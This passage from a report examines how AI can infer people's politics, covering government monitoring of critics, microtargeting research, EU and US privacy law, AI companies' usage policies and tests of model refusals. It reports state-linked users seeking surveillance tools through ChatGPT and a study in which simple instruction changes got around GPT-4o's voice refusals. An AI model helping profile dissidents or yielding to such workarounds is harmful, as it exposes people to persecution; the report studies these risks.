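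ICE has acted against some critics in person. Joffe-Block (2026), in *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices*, reported that agents had tracked a New York man to his house, an airport and a hotel over a critical email. ICE needed neither AI nor inference to find him, because he had sent the email to the head of the agency. In June, agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, an online content creator, while she was working at a polling site. According to Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, they gave her a written warning over a post identifying the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. DHS later alleged that Gonyea had published the agent's home address. She denies it and has filed a records request for the evidence.

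DHS has used subpoenas to make social media companies identify anonymous critics. It has issued hundreds of them, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026 quoted in Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*. The Journal found ten people who had challenged the subpoenas. Judges had upheld four, DHS had abandoned three, and three were pending. Prosecutors had charged nobody in these cases.

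The American Civil Liberties Union has since brought a class action on behalf of four anonymous users, accusing the government of a "bad-faith" investigation meant to punish dissent. A judge will hear arguments on 6 January 2027 about blocking the subpoenas, according to the Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). One of the four had posted "Burn ICE to the ground", which a model or a person could struggle to classify as criticism or a threat.

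Earlier American cases also mostly involve people who had spoken openly. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, reports that ICE used social media to track Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, and to locate members for arrest. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill*, the US Postal Service used AI tools in 2021 to follow right-leaning accounts discussing protests against lockdowns.

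ICE has a separate plan to monitor social media around the clock, aimed at finding out where people are rather than what they believe. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) explains that contractors would turn public posts into leads for immigration enforcement, sometimes within 30 minutes.

### Visa holders' posts

Screening foreigners for their sympathies requires more inference. In March 2025, State Department officials said they would use AI to revoke the visas of people "who appear to support Hamas or other designated terror groups", according to Freedom House's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance*. The stated goal of the program, called "Catch and Revoke", is to combat terrorism and antisemitism. Some people praise Hamas outright, but a student who posts a photograph from a vigil for the dead in Gaza hasn't said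 what she thinks of Hamas, so labeling her a supporter would be a guess. The State Department doesn't seem to have published an error rate.

In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student visas to make their social media profiles public, so that officers could look for hostility towards the United States, its culture or its institutions. Officers could also treat a hidden or missing online presence as a possible sign of evasion.

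It is unclear how much of the work AI has done. At a trial in July 2025, an ICE official testified that analysts had reviewed a list of about 5,000 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. Its entries are based on what those people said or did in public, so this was again mainly a search for critics.

After the trial, the court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The case is now on appeal, and the government made its latest argument in *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), a filing posted by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that another federal judge, Noël Wise, ruled against speech-based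 deportation of foreign students in August 2026. *Federal court rules the statutes the Trump admin used*, from the free-speech group FIRE, reports that the court ruled against the legal provisions themselves.

In a third case, three labor unions sued in October 2025 to challenge the monitoring directly. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that announced the suit, said the surveillance had frightened citizens as well as noncitizens into silence. *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (EFF, 2025) describes a program that uses AI to monitor the lawful speech of noncitizens. This is the plaintiffs' account, and no court has yet decided whether it is right. However, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case on 1 October 2026, EFF (2026) reported.

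### What AI companies have found

AI companies can see some of what governments ask their models to do. OpenAI's threat report of February 2025 describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a monitoring tool, also meant to find critics. According to the pitches, it would scan X, Facebook, Telegram and other sites for calls to protest over human rights in China, and send reports to the Chinese authorities. The tool itself seems to have run on Meta's Llama.

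In October 2025, OpenAI reported on accounts that it suspected of links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted a plan for a "probe" that would search foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records, to warn officials about Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The second system would have flagged people who had said nothing political. OpenAI, which forbids such uses, banned the accounts. The report doesn't show that anyone built either system.

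OpenAI's February 2026 report describes what can happen after officials find a critic. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit accounts of operations against dissidents abroad. In one account, operators posing as American immigration officials warned a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law.

These reports probably reveal only a small part of the activity. OpenAI can't see what people do with Llama or a Chinese model on their own computers, and a competent security service would use one of those. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on leading AI companies to do more to stop repressive governments from misusing American technology across borders. That would help most against governments that depend on those companies.

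A government can put pressure on a critic who has fled abroad by threatening relatives who stayed behind. For *Psychological and Emotional War* (2022), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, interviewed activists who had moved to Canada, and some described such threats. To make them, a government needs to know who the critic and the relatives are, but it doesn't need to know the relatives' politics.

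The best-documented case of a state acting on inferred disloyalty comes from Xinjiang in western China, and it predates today's language models. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there. The app was part of a system that gathered data about residents and flagged some for investigation. Behavior treated as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbors and leaving home by the back door. Leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that the system flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained 706 on criminal grounds. China says it was fighting terrorism and called the documents fabricated.

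### Why a weak guess can be enough

Suppose a country has a million adults, of whom 10,000 would join a protest against the government. The government runs a program that labels the same share of protesters and non-protesters correctly:

| Accuracy | Protesters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,000 | 198,000 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% |
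| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Whether a 3.9 percent hit rate is good enough depends on how much the government minds being wrong. Let B be the value it puts on catching one real opponent, C the cost it puts on punishing one person by mistake, and p the chance that a flag is right. Punishing the person seems worthwhile to the government if:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. By that standard, C is ten times B, so p must be above 91 percent, and even the program with 99 percent accuracy falls far short. For a government willing to punish 30 loyal people to catch one opponent, p needs to be only 3.2 percent, which even the weakest program in the table achieves.

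Bad guesses still cause problems for such a government, because it can't easily interrogate 206,000 people and some of those it wrongs will turn against it. Weak guesses are therefore most useful for penalties that take officials almost no effort, such as refusing a visa or leaving a passport application unanswered. Officials can also use the list to decide whom to investigate first, since the people on it are nearly four times as likely as average to be protesters.

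A wrong label is hard to contest when a model has inferred it from someone's writing. Gonyea can deny that she published an address and demand to see the post. But a woman labeled a probable opponent because of how she writes about gardening has no statement to deny or explain. If she says she is loyal, officials can say she is hiding her real views, and the secret ballot stops her from proving that she voted for the government.

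### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, made the most famous attempt to use inferred traits in a campaign. It worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Trump's in 2016. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, gathered Facebook data for the consultancy's parent company through a quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data collection had affected up to 87 million people.

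The plan resembled the 2013 research on Facebook Likes. A model would infer each voter's personality, and the campaign would choose a message to fit. An anxious voter might see an advertisement about crime, and an outgoing voter might see one about a rally. When journalists exposed the data collection in March 2018, the company's own boasts helped convince many people that it had swung the election.

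Later evidence made the company look much less powerful. Kogan told colleagues that his predictions were six times more likely to get all five of a person's personality traits wrong than to get all five right. He had a reason to play down his work, but Britain's data protection regulator, Elizabeth Denham, reached a similar view with access to the company's files. She told Parliament in an October 2020 letter that the company's methods were mostly standard and that its own staff had doubted their accuracy. Trump's campaign staff said they had relied on the Republican Party's data instead. Nobody has shown that the personality scores changed a meaningful number of votes.

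Sorting voters by their likely vote may have mattered more than sorting them by personality. In 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a database from Trump's 2016 campaign that covered almost 200 million Americans. The database listed 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence", which the broadcaster said was for people the campaign hoped would stay at home. Black turnout fell in 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, so the fall is weak evidence that deterrence worked.

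### Do matched messages persuade better?

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) gave the strongest early support for personality targeting. In its experiments, which reached about 3.5 million Facebook users, advertisements matched to a personality trait inferred from Likes got up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched ones. But Facebook's software chose which users in each group saw the advertisements, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The advertisements were also for products such as cosmetics, and people change what they buy more readily than they change their political views.

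In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured how a set of political advertisements affected different kinds of people, then used the results to choose an advertisement for each new participant. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, this targeting worked at least 70 percent better on average than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the advertisement with the best overall result, though most of the gain came from one of the two policies tested. Using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain, so a campaign might need only people's party or age, not a detailed profile.

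Language models can instead write a new message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 do this in an experiment with 8,587 people, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Messages tailored to a reader's personal details moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, and untailored ones by 6.20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped.

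Tailoring looked more effective in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), where 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had facts such as its opponent's age and party, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger study, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to pack its arguments with information, had much larger effects.

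The political experiments also gave the persuader an advantage, because participants had supplied the facts about themselves. A campaign that inferred those facts would sometimes get them wrong, and a misdirected message can backfire. Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, found that voters punished candidates for appeals aimed at a group they didn't belong to, and that these losses cancelled out the gains among people who did belong.

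Suppose a general message wins over 10 voters in every 1,000, one matched to the voter's politics wins over 13, and a mismatched one wins over 5. If the campaign guesses voters' politics correctly 80 percent of the time, targeting wins over 11.4 voters. If it guesses correctly 60 percent of the time, targeting wins over 9.8, fewer than the general message would. With these invented figures, targeting works better than the general message only if more than 62.5 percent of the guesses are right. GPT-4o would guess party accurately enough if it had many texts by each Reddit user, but probably not if it had only one.

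A campaign that uses a chatbot may not need to infer voters' politics. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes conversations between language models and voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The voters said which candidate they preferred and which issues they cared about before the chatbot began to argue. The conversations shifted support for candidates by more than political advertisements usually do.

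## Does the law protect a guess about someone's politics?

European Union privacy law treats a computed guess about a named person's politics as sensitive data, and a company usually needs that person's explicit consent to make one. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court set a €13 million fine for the national postal company for making such guesses about roughly 2.2 million people. These rules work only if somebody finds out about the guess. American law gives much less protection, and the election laws that protect the ballot mostly don't cover predictions.

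### Laws against learning a vote

Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to try to find out, inside a polling station, which candidate a voter there has chosen or is about to choose. It is also an offence to pass on what someone learned there. A campaign that predicts the same vote from its own office breaks neither rule, even if the prediction is correct.

Germany's criminal code sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for breaking a rule that protects ballot secrecy in order to learn how someone voted. A prosecutor has to show the breach as well as the motive, and reading a voter's public posts isn't a breach, even if the reader wants to learn how that person voted.

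Georgia's law looks more promising because it makes it a felony to knowingly disclose another person's vote without her consent, even outside polling stations. Suppose a boss uses a model to guess that Ann voted for X, then announces that she did. A prosecutor would have to argue that a correct guess counts as a disclosure and prove how Ann really voted, which might require Ann to reveal her vote.

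Until the polls close, nobody in Britain may publish a forecast based on what people say after they have voted, so publishing one drawn from postal voters' posts about their ballots could be illegal. But the rule exists to stop early results from influencing other voters, and a private guess about one person doesn't break it.

Laws against bribing or threatening voters apply no matter how the offender chose the targets. In an American federal election, paying someone not to vote is a crime whether a model or a neighbor identified her as an opponent.

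### Sensitive data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 9 forbids organisations to process "special category" data unless an exception applies. This category includes personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and data about health and sex life. Processing covers almost anything done with a computer, so a recruiter who asks a language model to guess a candidate's politics is processing data, though she wouldn't be if she only made the guess herself.

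Three exceptions matter most here. The person can give explicit consent, though regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer. An organisation can use data that the person has "manifestly made public". And a country can pass a law permitting the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, as some have done to let political parties keep records of voters' opinions.

The word "revealing" in Article 9 left it unclear whether the article covers beliefs that have to be inferred from the data. The Court of Justice of the EU answered that question in 2022 in a Lithuanian case, C-184/20. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission posted the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could use it to deduce someone's sexual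 orientation. The court ruled that publishing the name counted as processing special category data, because Article 9 would lose much of its effect if it didn't cover indirect evidence. The ruling formally concerned only sexual orientation, but its reasoning applies equally well to political opinions.

A partner's name is strong evidence, whereas a restaurant review gives a weak probability at best. Later rulings have made that difference less important. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of Facebook users across other websites (C-252/21), the court held that Article 9 can apply even if the sensitive information is wrong and even if the company wasn't looking for it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated orders for medicine as health data even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

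The Meta ruling also narrowed the exception for public data. Clicking a "like" button on a political page doesn't make a user's opinion public unless she has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to everyone. In 2024 the court added that Meta could not process other data about Max Schrems's sexual orientation for advertising just because the privacy campaigner had spoken about it publicly.

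Under these rulings, the exception oddly leaves an unstated political opinion better protected than a stated one. If a woman posts publicly that she votes Green, an employer can argue that she has made that opinion public. The employer can't argue this about a model's guess that she votes Green if she has posted only restaurant reviews, because those make public only her taste in food. No court seems to have tested this on a language model yet.

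The GDPR has large gaps in its coverage of governments. It doesn't cover national security, and police follow a separate EU directive, which lets them process political opinions when strictly necessary.

### The Austrian Post case

Austrian Post delivers the country's mail and sells addresses to advertisers. From 2017 it added a score for each person's "party affinity". According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a ruling by the highest administrative court, the company hired pollsters to run anonymous surveys about age, education, income, home area and interest in election advertising. It then divided the population into marketing groups and used the surveys and regional election results to estimate how receptive each group was to each of five parties. It gave every named person the scores of their group, from "very low" to "very high",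 and sold the data to political parties.

The method used nothing the person had said, so it was crude compared with a language model reading someone's posts. If even a group average counts as sensitive once a company attaches it to a name, a guess based on someone's own writing should count too.

Press reports about the scores led the Austrian data protection authority to open an investigation in January 2019. It ordered the company to stop, and the company fought the order up to the highest administrative court, which rejected its arguments in December 2021:

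| Austrian Post's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The score describes an anonymous group, not a person | The company attached it to a named person, so it is information about that person, whether right or wrong |
| By that logic, publishing election results would be illegal too | Election results don't assign a presumed vote to any named person |
| An opinion can emerge only from something the person did or said | A suspected opinion exposes someone to the same discrimination as a real one |
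| Only some scores point to a preference | Rejecting a party, or not caring about it, is a political attitude too |

Austrian Post had also relied on an Austrian trade law that lets marketing companies classify people. A lower court had already rejected this argument in 2020 because marketing companies' business interests aren't a substantial public interest, according to *Austria*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

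However, the court agreed with a Supreme Court judgment that data don't become special category data merely because someone could draw vague conclusions about politics from them. Otherwise almost every address would qualify. The court didn't decide whether ordinary data, such as a home address, become sensitive once a company uses them to work out someone's politics.

Both limits matter for language models. If a model labels a named person "probably a Green voter", the label is special category data under this ruling. Maya, the imaginary job applicant whom a model scored 2.5 out of 5 for fit, has a weaker case. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof suggested asking whether an average, objective outsider could recognise the political opinion from the data, and no outsider could do that from "2.5". Her case would be much stronger if the vendor had saved the phrase "progressive instincts".

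### The man who asked for his score

One man learned of his score by asking Austrian Post for the data it held on him. VKI (2023), an Austrian consumer association, reports that the company had assigned him a high affinity score for the far-right Freedom Party. Austrian Post hadn't passed the score on, because he was on a list of people who refuse advertising. He said the label was shameful and had left him angry, exposed and unable to trust the company. He claimed €1,000.

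In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the score was special category data and that the company had needed his explicit consent, according to the law firm CMS. The Supreme Court also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether he could get compensation. The EU court answered in May 2023 that a person can't claim money just because a company broke the rules, according to its summary, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023). The person has to show that the breach caused them damage, but the damage doesn't have to be serious.

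The court left national judges to decide whether a claimant has suffered damage and how much compensation she should get. Someone who has only read an insulting score in a company's reply can show little damage beyond hurt feelings. A worker who lost her job over the same score could claim much more, but she would first have to prove that the score was the reason.

The regulator's fine against Österreichische Post took nearly seven years to settle. The EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019) records that the authority fined the company €18 million in October 2019. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, one court ended the proceedings, a higher court revived them, and the first court then set the fine at €16 million in December 2024. The higher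 court cut it to €13 million in June 2026.

Austrian Post had wrongly concluded that its scores weren't personal data, so it never checked whether Article 9 applied. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) called this gross negligence but counted the mistake in the company's favour when setting the fine. Another company would find it hard to make the same excuse now. The fine, which also covered the company's use of people's parcel records in marketing, works out at about €6 for each person profiled.

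### Newer European rules

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. One of them, according to OpenAI's customer guide *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, is sorting people by biometric data to infer their political opinions or religious beliefs. Biometric data come from the body or physical behavior, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. A company that guesses people's politics from their photographs therefore breaks the ban, but one that guesses from the words of their emails doesn't. A program that measured how people type, rather than what they type, might also break it.

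Another ban in the Act could cover some guesses made from text. It forbids "social scores" based on people's behavior or predicted characteristics if the scores lead to harmful treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what the person did. An employer might violate this ban by scoring applicants on ten years of posts about concerts and cars, then rejecting those who seemed left-wing, though this interpretation is not yet established.

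The Act also classes hiring software as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight that would make a hidden political score easier to find. But SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed on a new timetable for the high-risk rules in May 2026.

Campaigns face a stricter law, Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data from the person herself and she explicitly agreed to that use. Even with her consent, it may not profile her using special category data. A campaign that collected strangers' posts, inferred their parties and chose advertisements to match would break all three conditions. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than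 comply. The targeting rule covers only online advertising, so a campaign that used the same guesses to decide which doors to knock on would have to comply only with the GDPR.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a belief, which would have undone most of the 2022 ruling. The Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal.

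The published proposal includes a narrow exception for sensitive data, such as political views, that end up in AI training sets, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove what they found. If removal took too much effort, they would have to stop the data from shaping the model's output. The exception would not let a company set out to infer someone's politics.

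The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had removed that change, and the campaign group EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The narrower definition mainly concerned data that a company can't link to an identifiable person, so it would have done little for a company that attaches guesses to names. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that negotiators had a provisional deal on the AI Act part of the package, while the changes to the GDPR had fallen behind.

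### American privacy law

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular fields, such as medical records and credit reports, but no general privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has occasionally used this power against companies that infer facts about people. In 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling sensitive information, including people's political activities and religious views, that it had derived from the movements of their phones. That case was largely about location data collected without proper consent, so the commission has much less to object to when a company reads public posts.

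About 20 states have general privacy laws, and California's is the most useful to someone who wants to see a business's guess about them. It counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or predispositions. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences a business made internally, including those drawn from public sources, even though the law exempts much public information itself, such as voter files and posts that anyone can read.

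California's law also covers job applicants, unlike most other state laws. If Maya lives there and the construction company is large enough for the law to apply, she can ask what it inferred about her, and she might see the words "progressive instincts". She might not be able to make the company delete them, because the general right to deletion covers only data that the company collected from her.

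California's list of sensitive information includes religious belief and union membership but not political opinion. Colorado requires consent for "sensitive data inferences", which under its rules include conclusions drawn from ordinary data. A company there generally needs consent to infer that a customer is Muslim, but not that she is a Democrat. Virginia also protects data revealing religious beliefs but not data revealing political ones.

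State privacy laws mostly don't cover campaigns. California's applies to for-profit businesses, and Virginia's exempts political organisations by name. The data brokers that supply campaigns have more duties. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use one state website to tell every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers have had to process these requests since August. The requests don't apply to public records such as the voter file.

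Stricter state laws could conflict with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped companies from using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors, partly because the Court treated the use of data as speech. A company could argue that a guess based on public posts is an opinion it has a right to hold. A state would have a better chance of defending a law that bans firing people because of such guesses than a law that bans making them.

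The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless the person consents, another statute allows it, or the records are part of authorised law enforcement. The law enforcement exception is broad, and the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover a student on a visa. It is also unclear whether a guess about the beliefs of someone who has never spoken about politics counts as a record of how she "exercises" a right.

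### Who would know?

Austrian Post kept its scores in a database and sold them, so journalists could find them and customers could request them. But the company didn't always answer requests in full. In another Austrian case, reported by the legal database JUSLINE, it told a man about a probability score labelled "Konservativ" only after he sued.

The GDPR is meant to prevent such secrecy. A company that gets personal data from another source must normally tell the people concerned, and assess the risks before doing anything likely to endanger their rights. Austrian Post did both badly, according to 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025), a consultancy's account of the €16 million ruling. These duties depend on a company recognising that it is handling sensitive data. Austrian Post had persuaded itself that it wasn't, and a manager who asks a chatbot about "culture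 fit" may not consider the question.

Language models also make it easier to guess someone's politics without keeping a record. Suppose a manager pastes an applicant's posts into a chatbot, reads that she is probably a socialist and closes the window. In Vienna, he would almost certainly have broken the law. But if the applicant asks the company for her data, the company may truthfully reply that it has no record of her politics. The chatbot's provider may still have the conversation, but she doesn't know that it took place or which provider to ask.

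A regulator has more power than she does. It can demand a company's instructions to its software and the logs of its output, or rerun the software with altered posts to see whether the scores change. But it needs a reason to investigate that company, usually a complaint, a leak or a news story. If the manager had run Llama on his own laptop, even the provider would have no log. The Austrian investigation began with reports that the company was selling its scores, and a manager who makes one guess for his own use has no customers who could reveal it.

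## Should a model refuse to infer someone's politics?

A model should probably refuse to infer the politics of an identifiable private person who hasn't agreed to it, and answer most other requests. This rule would deter a curious manager more than a determined government, because anyone can download a model that refuses almost nothing. Several AI companies already restrict this kind of profiling in their terms of use. But those terms apply to customers and don't determine how a model responds, and there is little evidence of what today's models do when someone asks.

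### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November 2026, contains the broadest ban. It prohibits customers from using OpenAI's services to rate or sort people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and lists "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. The policy doesn't define sensitive attributes or mention political opinions. European law treats political opinions as sensitive but California's privacy law doesn't, so a customer in California could argue that the ban doesn't cover inferring them.

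It is also unclear whether consent matters. The same list bans facial recognition databases only if the people in them haven't consented, but its ban on classifying individuals has no such exception. Read literally, this would stop users from asking ChatGPT to assess their own politics. OpenAI probably didn't intend that, because the list follows a sentence about compromising "the privacy of others".

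OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also bars campaigns from using the company's models to decide which voter should receive which message, though they may use them to analyse data for their own operations.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has applied in its current form since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. It mentions political opinions only in a ban on inferring them from biometric data. It also forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activity or associations, even if the customer only analyses data collected earlier. Another clause forbids compiling dossiers on people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A manager who pastes in ten of an applicant's posts might argue that neither clause applies, because he isn't tracking anyone and means her no harm.

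Anthropic has separate guidance for AI agents, which can search the web and gather the posts themselves. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars customers from using agents to build profiles based on people's "sensitive characteristics", another undefined phrase. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* also announced a ban on voter and campaign targeting, but the current policy does not explicitly mention it.

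Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed in December 2024, bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent but has no rule about inferring their traits. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the chatbot Grok and has been on xAI's website since August 2026, has no such rule either. It bans stalking, violating people's privacy and doxing (publishing someone's private details).

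Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set their rules in a licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits users from trying to "infer private or sensitive information about individuals" unless they have a legal right to, and Llama 3 has a similar rule. The rule adds little to the law. An employer in Vienna who inferred an applicant's politics would probably break both the licence and the GDPR, while an employer in much of the United States might break neither. Meta also can't see what people do with Llama on their own computers.

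Companies can make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can approve police and intelligence uses but still bans mass domestic surveillance, and Meta considers requests from government agencies case by case. An official who wanted to sort residents by party could therefore ask for permission that a manager would never get. No company is publicly known to have granted it.

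A company that bans a use in its policy still has to enforce the ban, by training the model to refuse or by watching for customers who break the rule. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers listed prohibited uses in 2023, but only three disclosed how they enforced the list.

### What models refuse in tests

The clearest example of a company training a model to refuse political inference involves voices. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse "ungrounded" inferences about a speaker, meaning guesses that the sound alone can't support, such as those about intelligence, religious beliefs or "political attributes". The model was supposed to answer cautiously about traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent. The released model responded correctly 24 percentage points more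 often than an early version, but this figure combines both kinds of request, so it doesn't show how often the model refused to guess politics.

OpenAI's reason for this rule doesn't apply to text, because a person's old posts are real evidence of their party, while a guess from the sound of a voice is close to invention. The objection to using posts is privacy. GPT-4o's training evidently didn't stop it from guessing party from writing, since Lee and colleagues used it to do so on a collection of about 68,000 texts.

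Outside researchers found the voice refusals uneven. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some audio tasks that other models did well, and often apologised instead of answering. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that simple changes to the instructions could get around its refusals. With those changes, it refused to name the speaker in only 1.5 to 16.1 percent of recordings, depending on which of 12 public figures was speaking. In a test on emotions in a workplace, it refused only 43 percent of 174 requests, although its instructions told it to refuse them all. Given only a transcript, it refused every time. The researchers didn't test political attributes.

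More recent evidence comes from images. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, invented 40 people and gave models pictures and documents about them. The models had to work out which items belonged to the same person and what they revealed, such as an address or a medical condition. The share of tasks they refused varied enormously:

| Model | Refused | Correct, counting refusals as failures | Correct when it answered |
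|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| QvQ-72B | 9% | 63% | 70% |
| Gemini Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o were the most accurate models when they answered, so their low overall scores came mainly from refusing. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4, which anyone can download, rarely refused.

GPT-5 also refused more tasks at its highest level of reasoning (68 percent) than at its lowest (30 percent). At the lowest level it refused more often in English than in Chinese, and at the middle level it refused more often in Chinese. None of the tasks concerned politics, and newer models have replaced GPT-5. Still, the results show that a company can make a capable model refuse much more often than rival models do, though not consistently.

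Published tests of whether current models refuse to infer a named person's politics are hard to find. Timoneda's test came close. Most of the six systems often declined to place users on a political scale, but those users were asking about themselves and had already stated opinions. In Jain and colleagues' study, the models that declined to describe students' politics typically did so for lack of evidence, and might have answered if given more to read.

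Safety benchmarks can easily miss requests to infer someone's politics. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 prompts about political and social harms, which leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent. A question like "Which party does this person favor?" might be left out because a student could ask it as easily as the secret police.

A direct test would give models the same posts and vary only who is asking and who is said to have written them. It would also need to score the guesses for accuracy, because a model that guesses at random reveals no more than one that refuses.

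Researchers should also check whether a model's refusals protect everyone equally. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user along with prompts on topics such as abortion and Gaza. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 26 percent of the time when the biography described a conservative, 14 percentage points more than for the ideology with the lowest refusal rate. Neither result concerns political inference, but a model with similar refusal patterns might refuse to profile one party's supporters and agree to profile the other's.

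### Five requests

Suppose a woman pastes in her own blog posts and asks what they reveal about her politics. She can't invade her own privacy, and the answer may help her protect it, because people are bad at judging what a model can infer. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson had 262 people use a simulated social network for at least five minutes, then offered to show them what GPT-4o had inferred about them. Afterwards, 56.7 percent expected to think more carefully about what they did online. The profiles covered age, gender, region and personality, not politics, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone's behavior changed. About one in six people declined the offer, which is a reason for a model to wait until users ask before telling them what it can infer.

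Even this request carries some risk, because the woman's boss could order her to make it and show him the answer. This is also why a secret ballot gives voters no receipt showing how they voted, though a model's guess is much weaker evidence than a receipt.

Refusing to help a journalist sort 10,000 Senate speeches from left to right would protect nobody. The senators chose a public role and gave the speeches as part of it, their parties and votes are already public, and voters need to be able to judge them. The decision is harder for people on the edge of public life, such as a school principal who once spoke at a council meeting.

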